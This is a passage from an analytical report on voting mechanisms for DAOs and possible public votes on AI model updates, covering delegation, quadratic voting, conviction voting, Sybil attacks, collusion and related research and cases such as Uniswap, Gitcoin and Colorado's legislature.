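| Largest holder's share | 48% | 37% | 37% |
| Two largest voters' share | 53% | 60% | 41% |
| HHI | 0.258 | 0.206 | 0.154 |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 2 | 2 | 5 |

A single delegate cuts the largest holder's share of the vote from 48% to 37%, but the largest holder and the delegate together have 60%. If the delegate is independent, the largest holder needs four of the ten middle holders to reach half the votes, instead of one. If the largest holder controls the delegate, it can't lose. In either case, turnout rises from 62% to 81% of tokens, although only one more person has to read the proposal.

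Sharing the votes among 19 delegates leaves the largest holder with the same 37%, but the votes are less concentrated by the other three measures. In a liquid democracy, however, all 19 could quickly pass their votes to the same well-known expert. The votes would then be as concentrated as in the middle column, and many small holders might never notice.

### Why better-informed delegates can make worse decisions

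Kahng and colleagues examined the idea that giving votes to better-informed people must improve decisions. In their model, one of two options is correct and each voter has a fixed chance of choosing it. Voters delegate only to people they know who are more likely to be right than they are. The researchers measure the benefit as

gain = P(correct with delegation) − P(correct with direct voting)

In a simple example, all the voters know one expert who is right 80% of the time, while each of them is right two-thirds of the time. If they all delegate to the expert, the group is right 80% of the time. If they vote directly instead, their mistakes tend to cancel out, so a group of 11 is right about 90% of the time and a group of 101 more than 99.9%. Delegation therefore makes the group's decision worse, even though every voter chose someone better informed.

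Kahng and colleagues proved that when voters choose delegates using only what they know about the people around them, no method can improve decisions in some large electorates while guaranteeing negligible harm in the others. A central system could do both by limiting how many votes each delegate receives.

The proof covers the worst case, and delegation can do well under more typical conditions. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) showed that delegation is very likely to help in large groups if two conditions hold. The largest delegate's share of the votes must shrink towards zero as the group grows, and the people who end up voting must be better informed than the whole group by a margin that doesn't shrink.

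They also ran six experiments with 168 people in groups that already had social ties. For each topic, participants could answer eight questions or let someone else in their group answer. They delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases, and the less they knew about a topic, the more likely they were to delegate. More competent people tended to receive more votes, but in one experiment, a single person received over half the votes. The median DAO on Tally, where the largest delegate has 41.6% of delegated votes, doesn't seem close to meeting the first condition either.

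People may also delegate too often. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) proves that a small amount of delegation can always improve on everyone voting, provided there is more than one non-expert. In the paper's laboratory experiment, however, people delegated two to three times as often as they should have under the theory. Delegation did slightly worse than universal voting in three of four comparisons, although the differences were not statistically significant.

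The researchers then used the laboratory data to simulate more than 100,000 repetitions. When delegation and universal voting gave different answers, universal voting was right more than two-thirds of the time. Letting people abstain worked better than letting them delegate. Universal voting also did better than delegation in a second experiment, in which people judged the direction of moving dots.

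Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, likewise prefers abstention, including partial abstention, where unsure holders cast only some of their votes. This advice is sensible if all voters want the same thing, as Strnad and Mooers and colleagues all assume, but risky when a large holder wants something else. In the example electorate, abstention by 38,000 small holders gives the largest holder 48% of the votes.

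Even a large number of delegates can fail together. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies votes in which people choose delegates before some public information arrives, such as an audit or a misleading news story. Suppose ordinary voters are right 60% of the time whatever a safety report says. Delegates who study the report are right 90% of the time if it is accurate but only 40% if it is misleading. If both kinds of report are equally likely, the delegates average 65% and look like the better choice.

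With thousands of ordinary voters, a direct vote would almost always be right. If several hundred delegates who rely on the same report shared the votes equally, the result would almost always be right when the report was accurate and wrong when it was misleading, so it would be right only about half the time. Gilbert and colleagues suggest delegating only to people who are more reliable in both cases, though voters would need a way to identify them. Delegates voting on AI updates could face the same problem because they may have to rely on the developer's own summary of confidential tests.

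### Did the Pirate Party's delegates abuse their power?

Germany's Pirate Party ran the largest known trial of liquid democracy. Its members voted on party proposals through a website called LiquidFeedback, and could delegate their votes on everything, on one policy area or on a single issue. One linguistics professor collected so many delegations that *Der Spiegel* described the professor's vote as "like a decree".

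*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed 499,009 votes cast on 6,517 proposals between August 2010 and November 2013. It recounted the results without delegated votes, and 84.9% stayed the same. That is reassuring, but delegation still changed almost 1,000 results if the percentage applies to all the proposals.

On average, members with many delegations reversed the result in only about a third of the votes where they had the power to do so. They also sided with the majority of direct voters more often than ordinary members did. Kling and colleagues suggest that public voting and the threat of losing delegations restrained them.

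This is the best evidence that powerful delegates can behave well, but the delegates had little to gain by behaving badly. Most of the votes gauged members' opinions, and winning one didn't bring a delegate $24 million. A delegate who usually agrees with the majority could also save their power for the few votes that matter most to them. The researchers warn that this restraint may not last. Delegations became more concentrated over time, and many users stopped taking part after an argument about whether the system was democratic.

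Members had often disagreed with the delegates they chose. On proposals both had voted on before the delegation began, they agreed 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two random members. Members may have chosen delegates more for their knowledge or reputation than for their views.

### Whose interests do DAO delegates share?

*Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) tried to measure how well delegates match token holders in DAOs. The researchers collected discussions from 14 DAO forums and blockchain records from Aave, Compound, Uniswap, Nouns and the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which registers readable names for blockchain addresses. They linked forum usernames to blockchain addresses using public profiles and registered names, which gave them 15,259 posts from 391 addresses. They then used an AI model to extract the topics each person wrote about, and grouped people with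 similar topics.

They describe five groups, including people mainly interested in finance, in governance and in new projects, and conclude that delegations often don't match what token holders care about. The groups show that participants have different priorities, but not how often delegates disagree with the people who chose them, so the size of this mismatch remains unknown. The stated sizes of four groups also add up to 391, the total number of addresses, which leaves none for the fifth. People who post on governance forums are probably far more engaged than the average holder.

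The blockchain records are more informative about who delegates at all. In Uniswap, 92% of delegations went from a wallet to itself, because holders must register this way before they can vote. In ENS, the figure was only 29%, and one delegate had 6,614 delegators. ENS asked people to choose a delegate when they claimed their free tokens in 2021, which probably explains much of the difference. An AI developer could get millions of users to delegate by adding a similar step to account sign-up, but the design of that step would then determine who received most of the votes.

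Tally lets users rank delegates by how many votes they already have, which helps the largest delegates grow. Messias and Ide would prefer a tool like Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which compares a voter's answers to policy questions with the positions of political parties. Hall's *What happens when anyone can be your representative?* also recommends that DAOs not sort delegates by size. Hall advises the cryptocurrency research team at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has its own large network of delegates.

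### Uniswap and Andreessen Horowitz

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invested in Uniswap in 2020 and received a large allocation of its tokens. It kept some of the votes and delegated others to outside organisations. *Blockchain Governance (2024)* reports that about half of its delegations in Uniswap and Compound went to university blockchain clubs and 26% to startups. The firm promised to leave the votes with each delegate for at least six months, even if the delegate voted against the firm every time.

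Strnad sees this as a promising model. Small holders have little reason to search for good delegates, but an investor with a 40% stake receives 40% of the benefit from better decisions, so it has good reason to find well-informed people with different views and give them enough votes to matter. But the arrangement works only if the delegates are truly independent, and Strnad notes that delegates who want to keep their votes after the agreement ends may vote to please the investor.

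Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025) are more suspicious in *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*. They followed 84 wallets that had been among the five largest voters in at least one of 48 Uniswap votes between September 2020 and April 2022. They estimate that wallets linked to a16z received roughly 2,700 to 3,500 times as many votes from other wallets as the rest did. The linked wallets opposed a16z in only one of the eleven final votes the firm took part in. The researchers call the network "window-dressing" that makes Uniswap look less centralised than it is.

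Neither finding proves that a16z controlled its delegates. The first comparison appears to include the tokens that a16z delegated, so it may mostly show that the firm gave its delegates a lot of votes. The multiples are also large partly because the typical wallet in the sample had no delegated votes on most days. As for the second finding, other leading voters agreed with one another about as often. Some Uniswap members still complained that a16z's delegates had decided whole votes, and asked the firm to explain how it chose its delegates.

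In the example electorate, if the largest holder delegated 150,000 of its 300,000 tokens equally to ten friendly clubs, the HHI of votes cast would fall from 0.258 to 0.088 and the Nakamoto coefficient would rise from 2 to 7. But if the clubs always voted with the holder, its real power would not change. A developer could likewise make its vote look fairer by giving votes to universities and charities that depend on it for money.

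### How else delegates can be captured

Bongaerts and colleagues found that the leading Uniswap voters, excluding a16z's own wallet, together held an average of about 128 million votes delegated by others but only 40,000 of their own. People seemed to prefer delegates with small holdings, perhaps because such delegates looked more independent, even though they are cheaper to bribe.

Some delegates earn money from decisions they help to make. A delegate may work for a company that wants a grant, or be paid from the treasury whose budget is up for a vote. In a vote on an AI model update, the most knowledgeable delegates would often be researchers who receive funding or early access from the developer, and companies that build products on its models. Excluding them all would leave few people who understood the update.

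Holders could replace a conflicted delegate, but few seem to reconsider their choice. In Uniswap, delegation didn't change significantly during votes, and the researchers compare it to a long-term appointment. Changing a delegate also costs a transaction fee, which may be more than a small holder thinks the vote is worth. Uniswap's published token code removes a delegate's votes when the holder transfers the tokens, although Bongaerts and colleagues say delegates keep their votes after a sale. If a holder keeps the tokens and forgets about them, the delegate stays in place indefinitely.

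### Expiry dates, disclosure, pay and limits

Expiring delegations would stop delegates from indefinitely keeping votes that people have forgotten they delegated, but they could also help the largest holder. If only a tenth of the 19,000 small holders renewed, their delegate would have 19,000 votes instead of 190,000, and the largest holder's share would rise from 37% back to 47%. Expiry is therefore safest if holders get a clear reminder and can renew easily. The Pirate Party's records listed members as inactive after 180 days without a login, and that would be a reasonable time to ask holders to renew.

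Disclosure seems more useful for detecting capture than for preventing it. It lets voters and researchers see who supports a delegate. Bongaerts and colleagues could identify a16z's network only because the firm had published a list of its delegates. But publishing the list didn't stop those delegates from becoming powerful, and wallets with a registered public name didn't attract significantly more votes than anonymous ones.

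Many DAOs now pay delegates, often on condition that they vote regularly. Pay makes the job possible for people who aren't wealthy and don't work for an interested company. But tying it to regular voting rewards attendance more than judgement, since a delegate can earn it by following the majority every time. Research reviewed by Messias and Ide found that users who received delegations became more active but could also become more likely to follow the majority. Whoever sets delegates' pay also gains influence over them, and there is little evidence yet on whether paid delegates are harder to capture.

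Two other remedies limit how many votes one delegate can collect. The cap proposed by Kahng and colleagues would work in the example if it were set at 20,000 votes per delegate, because the small holders would then need at least ten delegates. But one person could evade it by opening ten accounts, so the cap would require identity checks. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) suggests asking each voter to name several acceptable delegates and having software choose among them to keep the largest total as small as possible. This greatly reduced concentration in the paper's simulations. The method would not help if the delegates were secretly allied, as the ten friendly clubs were.

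### AI agents that vote for people

An AI agent could act as each holder's personal delegate and read proposals without tiring. Event Horizon has tried this in Arbitrum, whose DAO gave it a pool of votes for ordinary members to direct. Each user tells an agent in a chat what they care about. The agent then reads the discussions, votes and reports its reasons to the user. Users can direct a particular vote or change the agent's general instructions at any time.

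Event Horizon announced that its pool grew from about 30 voters to over 100 after agents took over the voting, and that users created more than 120 agents in the first couple of weeks. These figures cover only the pool, which is a small part of Arbitrum's electorate, and they don't show whether users kept paying attention. An agent keeps voting after its owner loses interest, so the number of votes is now a weaker measure of participation. The extra voters also shared a pool of votes that the DAO had already provided, so they didn't necessarily raise turnout measured by tokens.

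The switch to agents came after someone used false identities to manipulate the pool. Event Horizon responded by tracking internet addresses and reading users' conversations with their agents to look for suspicious similarities. It can also freeze agents it suspects, although it promised to explain each decision and let users appeal. The operator acknowledges that this makes the pool more centralised but thinks the protection is worth it. It also argues that more agents make the pool harder to capture, but this is true only if each new agent represents a different person, because an attacker can create agents as easily as anyone else.

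Event Horizon argues that 1,000 agents who represent their users with 95% accuracy are better than ten people who vote for themselves. This depends on whether the agents' mistakes are independent or favor one side. Suppose 540 of 1,000 users support a proposal and 460 oppose it. If each agent has an independent 5% chance of voting the wrong way, the expected result is 536 to 464, and the proposal still passes. If the agents make 50 mistakes that all go against the proposal, it loses by 490 to 510.

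Agents that run on the same developer's model are more likely to make the same mistakes. They may misread the same sentence or share a slight preference for caution. An attacker could also write a proposal that misleads all of them at once. Work by Gilbert and colleagues suggests how damaging shared mistakes could be, although it is theoretical and concerns human delegates, not AI agents. Strnad proposes giving agents different sources of information and giving less weight to the votes of agents that share sources. Using models from several developers would also help, but less so if those models were trained on much of the same data.

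The danger is greatest when people let agents that run on a developer's model vote on that developer's own updates. One update could change how thousands of agents vote on the next, even if no user changed their instructions and nobody bought a token. The developer might not intend this, and voters would find it hard to detect because each agent would still give a plausible reason for its choice. A single company could shift the result by retraining its model, even though each voter formally had one vote.

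## Does quadratic voting weaken large holders?

Delegation brings more votes to a ballot, but every token of the largest holder still counts in full. Under quadratic voting, each extra vote from the same person takes more tokens than the last, which weakens a large holder who votes as one person. But a holder who can pose as many people regains the lost power, and may end up stronger than under one token, one vote.

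### The rule and the argument for it

In quadratic voting, each voter has a budget of credits, and casting v votes on a question costs v² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The number of votes therefore grows with the square root of spending, so a voter who spends 100 times as much gets only ten times the votes.

Quadratic voting is meant to measure how much people care. Suppose 60 users would slightly like a model update, gaining 1 unit of benefit each, and 40 would strongly dislike it, losing 3 units each. The update does twice as much harm as good (120 units against 60), but it passes an ordinary vote by 60 to 40. If people cast votes in proportion to how much they care, it fails by 120 votes to 60.

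Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, explain why people would vote in proportion. Take a voter who values winning at u credits and thinks that one more vote has a chance p of changing the result. That vote is worth p × u on average. After v votes, the next one costs about 2v credits, so the voter should stop when

p × u = 2v, which gives v = pu ÷ 2

If every voter assumes the same p, votes are proportional to u, and the side with more total value wins. Only quadratic pricing has this property. If v votes cost v³ credits, someone who cared twice as much as a neighbour would cast only 1.4 times as many votes. Higher powers would bring the system closer to one person, one vote. If v votes cost v^1.1 credits, the same person would cast 1,024 times as many votes as the neighbour, and the voter who cared most would decide the outcome.

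The argument holds only if voters value their unspent credits, usually because more ballots are coming. They must also know what the update is worth to them, which is doubtful for a safeguard whose test results are confidential. Finally, each voter must decide independently of the others.

*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) proves a version of the result that doesn't assume the same p for everyone. Voters in this model pay with money, and their values are independent draws from a distribution that everyone knows. As the electorate grows, the expected loss from wrong decisions shrinks towards zero. But when opinion leans to one side, people in a larger electorate buy fewer votes each, and the total stays about the same. A single extreme opponent can then afford to reverse the result. Such people do little damage on average because the chance that the electorate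 contains even one is roughly inversely proportional to its size.

Quadratic voting depends on voters acting independently, because people who cooperate can buy the same number of votes with fewer credits. One person who wants 100 votes spends 10,000 credits, but ten people who buy ten each spend 1,000 in total, and 100 people who buy one each spend 100. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, estimated how many colluders it would take to distort a vote of all Californians, using the state's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage as a guide. Three to seven of the most extreme voters could be enough if nobody expected them to collude. One person posing as one or two dozen voters could also distort the result.

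Weyl was still optimistic because he thought voters who expected a conspiracy would buy more votes themselves. It would then take roughly a thousand colluders, or hundreds of thousands of false identities, to do serious damage, and he thought the authorities would notice anything that large. These estimates are approximations rather than proofs, and they suit a state with an electoral roll better than a website where software can open accounts. In 2018, Lalley and Weyl advised against using quadratic voting in politics or company governance without more small trials.

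### Equal credits or square roots of tokens

Two quite different rules are called quadratic voting. Under one, every person receives the same number of credits and can't buy more. With 100 credits each, a billionaire and a student can both cast at most ten votes on a question. Wealth gives no direct advantage, although a rich voter can still pay other people for their votes. However, *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* notes that the agenda matters more. A developer could schedule a popular but trivial question just before a disputed update, so that users would have few credits left to vote on the update.

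The other rule, which DAO members have often proposed, gives each holder votes equal to the square root of their tokens. Someone with 100 times as many tokens has ten times as many votes, so wealth still matters, but less. Holders usually keep their tokens after voting, so they give up nothing by voting on a question they barely care about. Lalley and Weyl's argument depends on voters paying for their votes, so it doesn't support this version.

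In the example electorate, the square root seems to work very well until the largest holder divides 300,000 tokens among 3,000 wallets.

| Votes cast by | One token, one vote | Square root, one wallet each | Square root, largest holder splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest holder | 300,000 (48%) | 548 (6%) | 30,000 (79%) |
| Ten middle holders | 300,000 (48%) | 1,732 (20%) | 1,732 (5%) |
| 2,000 small holders | 20,000 (3%) | 6,325 (74%) | 6,325 (17%) |

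The general result takes one line. A holder who splits T tokens equally over n wallets has T/n in each, and each wallet casts √(T/n) votes, so the total is

n × √(T/n) = √(nT)

A holder who splits the same tokens evenly across four times as many wallets gets twice as many votes. The largest holder needs only 217 wallets to outvote everyone else. If the ten middle holders also split their tokens into wallets of 100, the largest holder's share falls to 45%, close to where it started. The square root then has little effect on the large holders, because they have all split their tokens.

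### Can fees stop a holder from splitting?

Opening wallets and voting from them costs money, and some supporters of square-root voting hoped that this would be enough to deter splitting. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, proved that it isn't. If a wallet with m tokens has any votes at all, someone with a tokens can fill about a/m such wallets, so their votes grow at least in proportion to their holdings. This is true of any rule that looks only at wallet balances. Under the square root, with a cost of c tokens per wallet, the most votes that a tokens can produce is roughly

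V = a ÷ (2√c)

The attacker reaches this maximum by leaving c tokens in each wallet, so half the budget goes on fees. If tokens in the example cost $1 and each wallet costs $1 to set up and use, an outsider could match all 8,604 votes in the middle column of the table for about $17,200. Under one token, one vote, the same attack would cost $620,000. A $100 fee would raise the cost of the quadratic voting attack only to about $172,000, and it would shut out the small holders, who each hold $10 in tokens.

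Bennett and colleagues also recalculated the ten latest votes as of April 2026 in each of five DAOs, as if the square-root rule had applied. They calculated the average cost of matching every vote cast.

| DAO | One token, one vote | Square root, with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 |
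| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 |

On Uniswap, an attacker who kept the same $74,900 in one wallet would have only 0.38% of the votes needed. A voting rule that favored small holders even more would make the attack cheaper. If votes grew with the fourth root of tokens, the Uniswap attack would cost about $1,300.

The real figures would probably be higher, because other holders might turn out to vote against the attack and because the calculation takes the square root of the total tokens at each voting address, including delegates' addresses. A delegate with 1,000 tokens from each of 1,000 holders therefore gets 1,000 votes. If the DAO took the square root of each holder's tokens before adding them up, the same delegate would have about 31,600. But even an attack 30 times as expensive would be far cheaper than buying a majority today.

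Fees that rise steeply with each extra wallet could deter large holders from splitting their tokens, but a DAO can charge such fees only if it knows which wallets belong to the same person.

### Colorado's lawmakers

A legislature doesn't have this problem because everyone knows who its members are. In spring 2019, the Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives had to choose among 107 bills. The Colorado Sun (2019) reported that the bills would have cost more than $120 million, against a budget of about $40 million. The year before, each member had cast 15 equal votes, which produced what the organiser, Chris Hansen, called "this big blob" of bills with similar support.

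This time, each of the 41 members received 100 tokens to spend under the quadratic rule. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, nobody put all their tokens on one bill, and a bill on equal pay for women won by a wide margin. The ballot was advisory, and party leaders later funded some low-ranked bills they thought too important to drop. Proposed referendums on sports betting and taxpayer refunds also received few votes. Hansen believed members had saved their tokens because they expected both to go ahead anyway. Saving tokens this way is sensible under the theory, but it means a low score can hide strong support.

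Democrats in the state Senate ranked their favourite bills instead. Rachel Zenzinger, Hansen's counterpart there, thought this reached a similar result more simply. Members of the two chambers knew different bills well, so their lists don't show which method was better.

The House kept using the quadratic rule. *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, published by RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes the method, describes polls in both chambers from 2021 to 2023, including one by Senate Republicans. State agencies also tried it, though the governor's office didn't adopt all of their results. In *Order Re* (2024), a Denver District Court judge ruled that the anonymous polls broke Colorado's open-meetings law because voters couldn't see what their representatives had supported. The judge considered the quadratic rule itself lawful if members used it openly. Goodland's *The votes are in and here’s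 what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* reports that House Democrats switched to a new process that spring.

The Colorado vote is good evidence that ordinary people can use quadratic voting and that it separates strong preferences from weak ones. It provides little evidence about capture, because the voters were a few dozen colleagues from one party, nobody could add a false member, and leaders could overrule the result.

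### Gitcoin's fake donors

Gitcoin has faced much more determined opponents. It shares out money for open-source software using quadratic funding, a related rule in which small donations decide how to divide a sponsor's larger pool. If donors give a project c₁, c₂ and so on, the project should receive in total

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

The pool pays the difference between this total and the donations, scaled down if there isn't enough money. A hundred donors who give $1 each attract $9,900 from the pool, while a single donor who gives $100 attracts nothing.

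False identities therefore bring an immediate cash reward. In Gitcoin's example, a 4-credit donation from one account counts as 4, but four 1-credit donations count as 16. Splitting a donation among n accounts multiplies the project's total by n. Transaction fees made this expensive until the seventh funding round, when donors could start using a cheaper payment network. Gitcoin concluded that it had to make identities more expensive instead.

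Before Gitcoin's tenth round, its *Defending Quadratic Funding In Grants Round 10 And Beyond* acknowledged that people were attacking the system by inventing donors and projects. Many attackers also gave to genuine projects to hide the pattern. Gitcoin's *Sybil Analysis* describes other donors who scattered small sums in the hope of free tokens, or to make automated wallets look genuine, rather than to take money from the matching pool.

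Gitcoin responded with a digital passport. Gitcoin's *Sybil Resistance in Quadratic Funding* lists the passport's "stamps", which include accounts on GitHub, LinkedIn and other sites, a history of blockchain transactions, and verification by BrightID, a network in which people vouch for one another. Gitcoin also worked with the engineering firm BlockScience to open its donation data to outside reviewers. *How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding* proposed an algorithm called the Optimality Gap to find real people who were secretly cooperating, and invited the community to invent attacks to test it on.

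These defences make cheating more expensive, but Gitcoin's *Red Team vs Blue Team* still calls false identities and collusion open research problems. Stamps are also a kind of fee on each identity, and by the formula above, making each identity 100 times more expensive makes an attack on a square-root token vote only ten times more expensive, unless the attacker runs out of identities to buy.

### Proving that each voter is one person

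Equal credits make identity checks even more important. Splitting tokens over n wallets multiplies a holder's votes by √n, but opening n false accounts with 100 credits each multiplies them by n. *Identity Amortization* (2026) recounts the computer scientist John Douceur's result that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, a network can't in general stop one person from posing as many. A developer that wants equal credits must therefore check identities itself or trust someone else to do it.

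Passports and other official documents are the most familiar identity check. Requiring them would exclude the hundreds of millions of people who have none, and even at $1 a person, checking 300 million users would cost $300 million. Users would also have to link their legal name to an account that may hold private conversations. Many wouldn't bother, judging by how few tokens Goldfinch's holders registered under a similar requirement.

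Social graphs can be used to identify false accounts from people's connections, without identity documents. The method begins with accounts known to be genuine and follows short random paths from friend to friend. False accounts can befriend each other, but few real people befriend them, so the paths seldom reach them. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites research showing that some of these methods fail against attacks at the edge of a network, where genuine members also have few links. In Duniter, software for community currencies, members certify one another directly, and *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) examines how far rules about who has certified whom can alone prevent false accounts. Most AI users have no reason to connect with other users of the same model, so a developer would have to use a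 social network's graph.

Biometric checks aim to ensure that each account belongs to a different person. The best-known system, World, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that people who download the app must still visit an Orb to get "proof of human". World had scanned fewer than 20 million people by the end of 2025, while hundreds of millions use a leading model. World is expanding, and Dina's *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (2026) reports integrations with Zoom, Docusign, Okta and Tinder.

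Privacy is a serious objection to iris scans, since people can change a stolen password but not their irises. In 2024, regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered World to stop collecting scans there. Using World for votes on AI models could also create a conflict of interest, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded it. If OpenAI relied on World for a vote on its models, another of Altman's ventures would decide who counted as a voter.

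Even a perfect scan shows only that a person once enrolled, and that person can rent the account to someone else. Bennett and colleagues warn that a wealthy attacker could buy credentials for much less than a DAO's treasury is worth. Quadratic voting with equal credits may make each rented account more useful to a buyer. Suppose most users cast one vote on a question and save their other credits. A buyer who spends all 100 credits in an account gets 10 votes, so 50,000 extra votes require 5,000 accounts. At $10 an account, that costs $50,000. Under one person, one vote, the buyer would need 50,000 accounts, which would cost $500,000.

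AI agents make the weaker checks easier to pass. An agent can run a social media account for months, chat with real people and collect stamps, work that attackers used to pay people to do. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied a registry in which users leave feedback on AI agents. On one blockchain, Base, it flagged 92.6% of the feedback that claimed proof of payment as coming from false identities, the same rate as for feedback with no evidence of any transaction. Its method may have flagged some honest feedback, but the matching rates suggest that evidence accounts supply about themselves does very little to show that they are genuine.

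*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost, so agents can't have their own proof of personhood. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each person at most one root credential and tying all their agents to it. World has outlined checks of this kind, and Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) describes its version for banks. If each credential carried 100 credits, a user with 1,000 agents would still have only 100. But someone who had rented 1,000 credentials would have 100,000 credits, and every agent would pass the check.

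### Collusion among real people

Even if a developer solved all of this and knew that each account belonged to one person who controlled it, groups could still gain by coordinating. Imagine 100 employees of a company that wants a looser safeguard. Acting alone, each might cast one vote, since a second takes more credits than the first and most of the benefit goes to colleagues. If they agree to act for the group, each can spend all 100 of their credits on 10 votes, raising their total from 100 votes to 1,000. Under one person, one vote, they would have 100 votes whether or not they coordinated.

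Voters who coordinate might be doing nothing wrong. *Quadratic voting and collusion* distinguishes collusion from an open coalition, such as the alliance between the Teamsters union and the American civil rights movement. Patients who campaign together for a medical safeguard are hardly capturing the vote. But quadratic voting rewards whoever coordinates best, and a company can coordinate its staff far more easily than scattered patients can find one another.

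Secret ballots make it harder to buy or coerce votes, as long as voters can't reliably prove how they voted. MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure), which Gitcoin has considered for its funding rounds, makes any receipt they show a buyer worthless as evidence.

1. Each voter registers a digital key and uses it to sign an encrypted vote.
2. The voter can secretly replace the key at any time before the deadline.
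3. A coordinator decrypts the messages and ignores votes signed with a key that the voter had already replaced.
4. The coordinator publishes the result with a mathematical proof that the count followed the rules.

Under MACI, a seller can show the buyer a signed vote, but the buyer can't tell whether it counted. The coordinator can tell, so voters must trust it not to reveal votes or take part in the buying. MACI also fails if the buyer controls the seller's key from the start. And it does nothing about the 100 employees if they trust each other, because they don't need proof.

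Secrecy is a problem when some voters represent others, as the Colorado ruling showed. A developer could keep ordinary users' votes secret and publish delegates' votes, but delegates could then prove to a vote buyer that they had voted as agreed.

Gitcoin has also tried giving less weight to donors who repeatedly support the same projects as each other, on the theory that independent donors would differ more. This reduces the reward for coordination whether or not anyone was paid, but it also penalises genuine communities, whose members tend to like the same things. If a developer applied this method to votes, a person or system would have to compare how individuals had voted over time, using records that a secret ballot is meant to hide.

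## Does conviction voting stop sudden takeovers?

Conviction voting can stop an attacker from winning in the last minutes of a ballot, because support for a proposal grows only while tokens stay committed to it. It does much less against a large holder or an outsider who can wait. Quadratic voting fails when a large holder can pose as many people, but conviction voting counts tokens, so splitting them among wallets gains nothing.

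### How support builds up

In conviction voting, token holders can back any open proposal and move their tokens at any time, with no polling day. Emmett (2022), in *Conviction Voting*, compares each proposal to a bucket with a small hole in the bottom. The bucket fills while tokens stay behind the proposal and drains when holders move them away. The proposal passes if the bucket reaches a set level.

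The software keeps a running total for each proposal, called its conviction. If it updates the total once a day, the rule is

y(t) = a × y(t−1) + x(t)

where y(t) is the conviction on day t, x(t) is the number of tokens behind the proposal that day, and a is the fraction of yesterday's conviction that carries over. If the same x tokens stay from the start,

y(t) = x × (1 − aᵗ) ÷ (1 − a)

which approaches a ceiling of x ÷ (1 − a). With a = 0.9, the ceiling is ten times the number of tokens. Support reaches 52% of it in a week, 77% in two weeks and 96% in 30 days. If every supporter leaves, half the conviction drains away in about six and a half days.

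In the example electorate, the 2,000 small holders who vote have 20,000 tokens between them, so their combined conviction can never exceed 200,000. The largest holder has 300,000 tokens and reaches a conviction of 300,000 on the first day. Conviction per token grows at the same rate for everyone, so if they all start together, the largest holder always has 15 times as much conviction as the small holders combined.

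### How much support a proposal needs

Groups mostly use conviction voting to share out money, and larger requests need more support. *The Trigger Function*, a technical notebook written for 1Hive, a DAO that funds community projects, gives the threshold as

y* = ρS ÷ ((1 − a) × (β − r/R)²)

Here r is the amount requested, R is the money in the fund and S is the number of tokens counted. No request can reach a share β of the fund, and ρ sets how hard it is to pass anything. The notebook uses β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.0025. With those values and all 1 million tokens counted, the example electorate would have these thresholds:

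| Share of fund requested | Conviction needed | Largest holder alone | All 40,000 small holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 625,000 | Day 3 | Day 2 |
| 5% | 1.11 million | Day 5 | Day 4 |
| 10% | 2.5 million | Day 18 | Day 10 |
| 12% | 3.91 million | Never | Day 36 |
| 15% | 10 million | Never | Never |

The 2,000 small holders who vote could never pass anything, because even the smallest request would need more than three times as many tokens as they have. The proposal in the last row would need every token in the DAO committed to it forever.

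1Hive counts only part of the token supply in S, which makes proposals easier to pass. If the example DAO counted just the 620,000 tokens in use, the lowest threshold would fall to 387,500, and the largest holder would exceed it on day 2.

### Surprise attacks and patient ones

The delay protects well against sudden surges of votes. At Compound, supporters of Proposal 289 cast 82% of their votes in the last 34 minutes. With a = 0.9 and continuous updating, support would reach only about 0.25% of its ceiling in that time, and a flash loan repaid within one transaction would add no support. But the group behind Proposal 289 had collected its tokens over four months, and could have committed them to the proposal earlier and waited for support to build.

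Emmett argues that conviction voting turns vote buying into "vote renting", because an attacker has to keep paying to keep influence. This is true of an attacker who wants to steer a DAO for years, but one who wants to win a single decision can return the tokens as soon as the proposal passes. In the example, an outsider with about 120,000 tokens could reach the lowest threshold in a week. If each token is worth $1 and loans charge 10% annual interest, borrowing them for that week would cost about $230 and require collateral.

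That is fewer tokens than an attacker would need in an ordinary vote, where the other holders could cast 620,000 votes against. The basic formula counts only support, so opponents who notice the attack cannot vote it down. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes it as an advantage that minorities with consistent interests can gradually gather enough support to pass proposals, but a company lobbying for a looser safeguard is also such a minority.

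A delay also doesn't help if nobody is watching. Term Finance's attacker held 90.66% of the registered votes in the largest vault, and the proposal was public for six days. If 1Hive's formula had applied and counted only registered votes, the attacker could have taken a tenth of the vault on day 4 and then made another request. The limit on each request would have kept the first loss much smaller, so the limit may be more useful than the delay.

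### 1Hive's dispute over splitting a request

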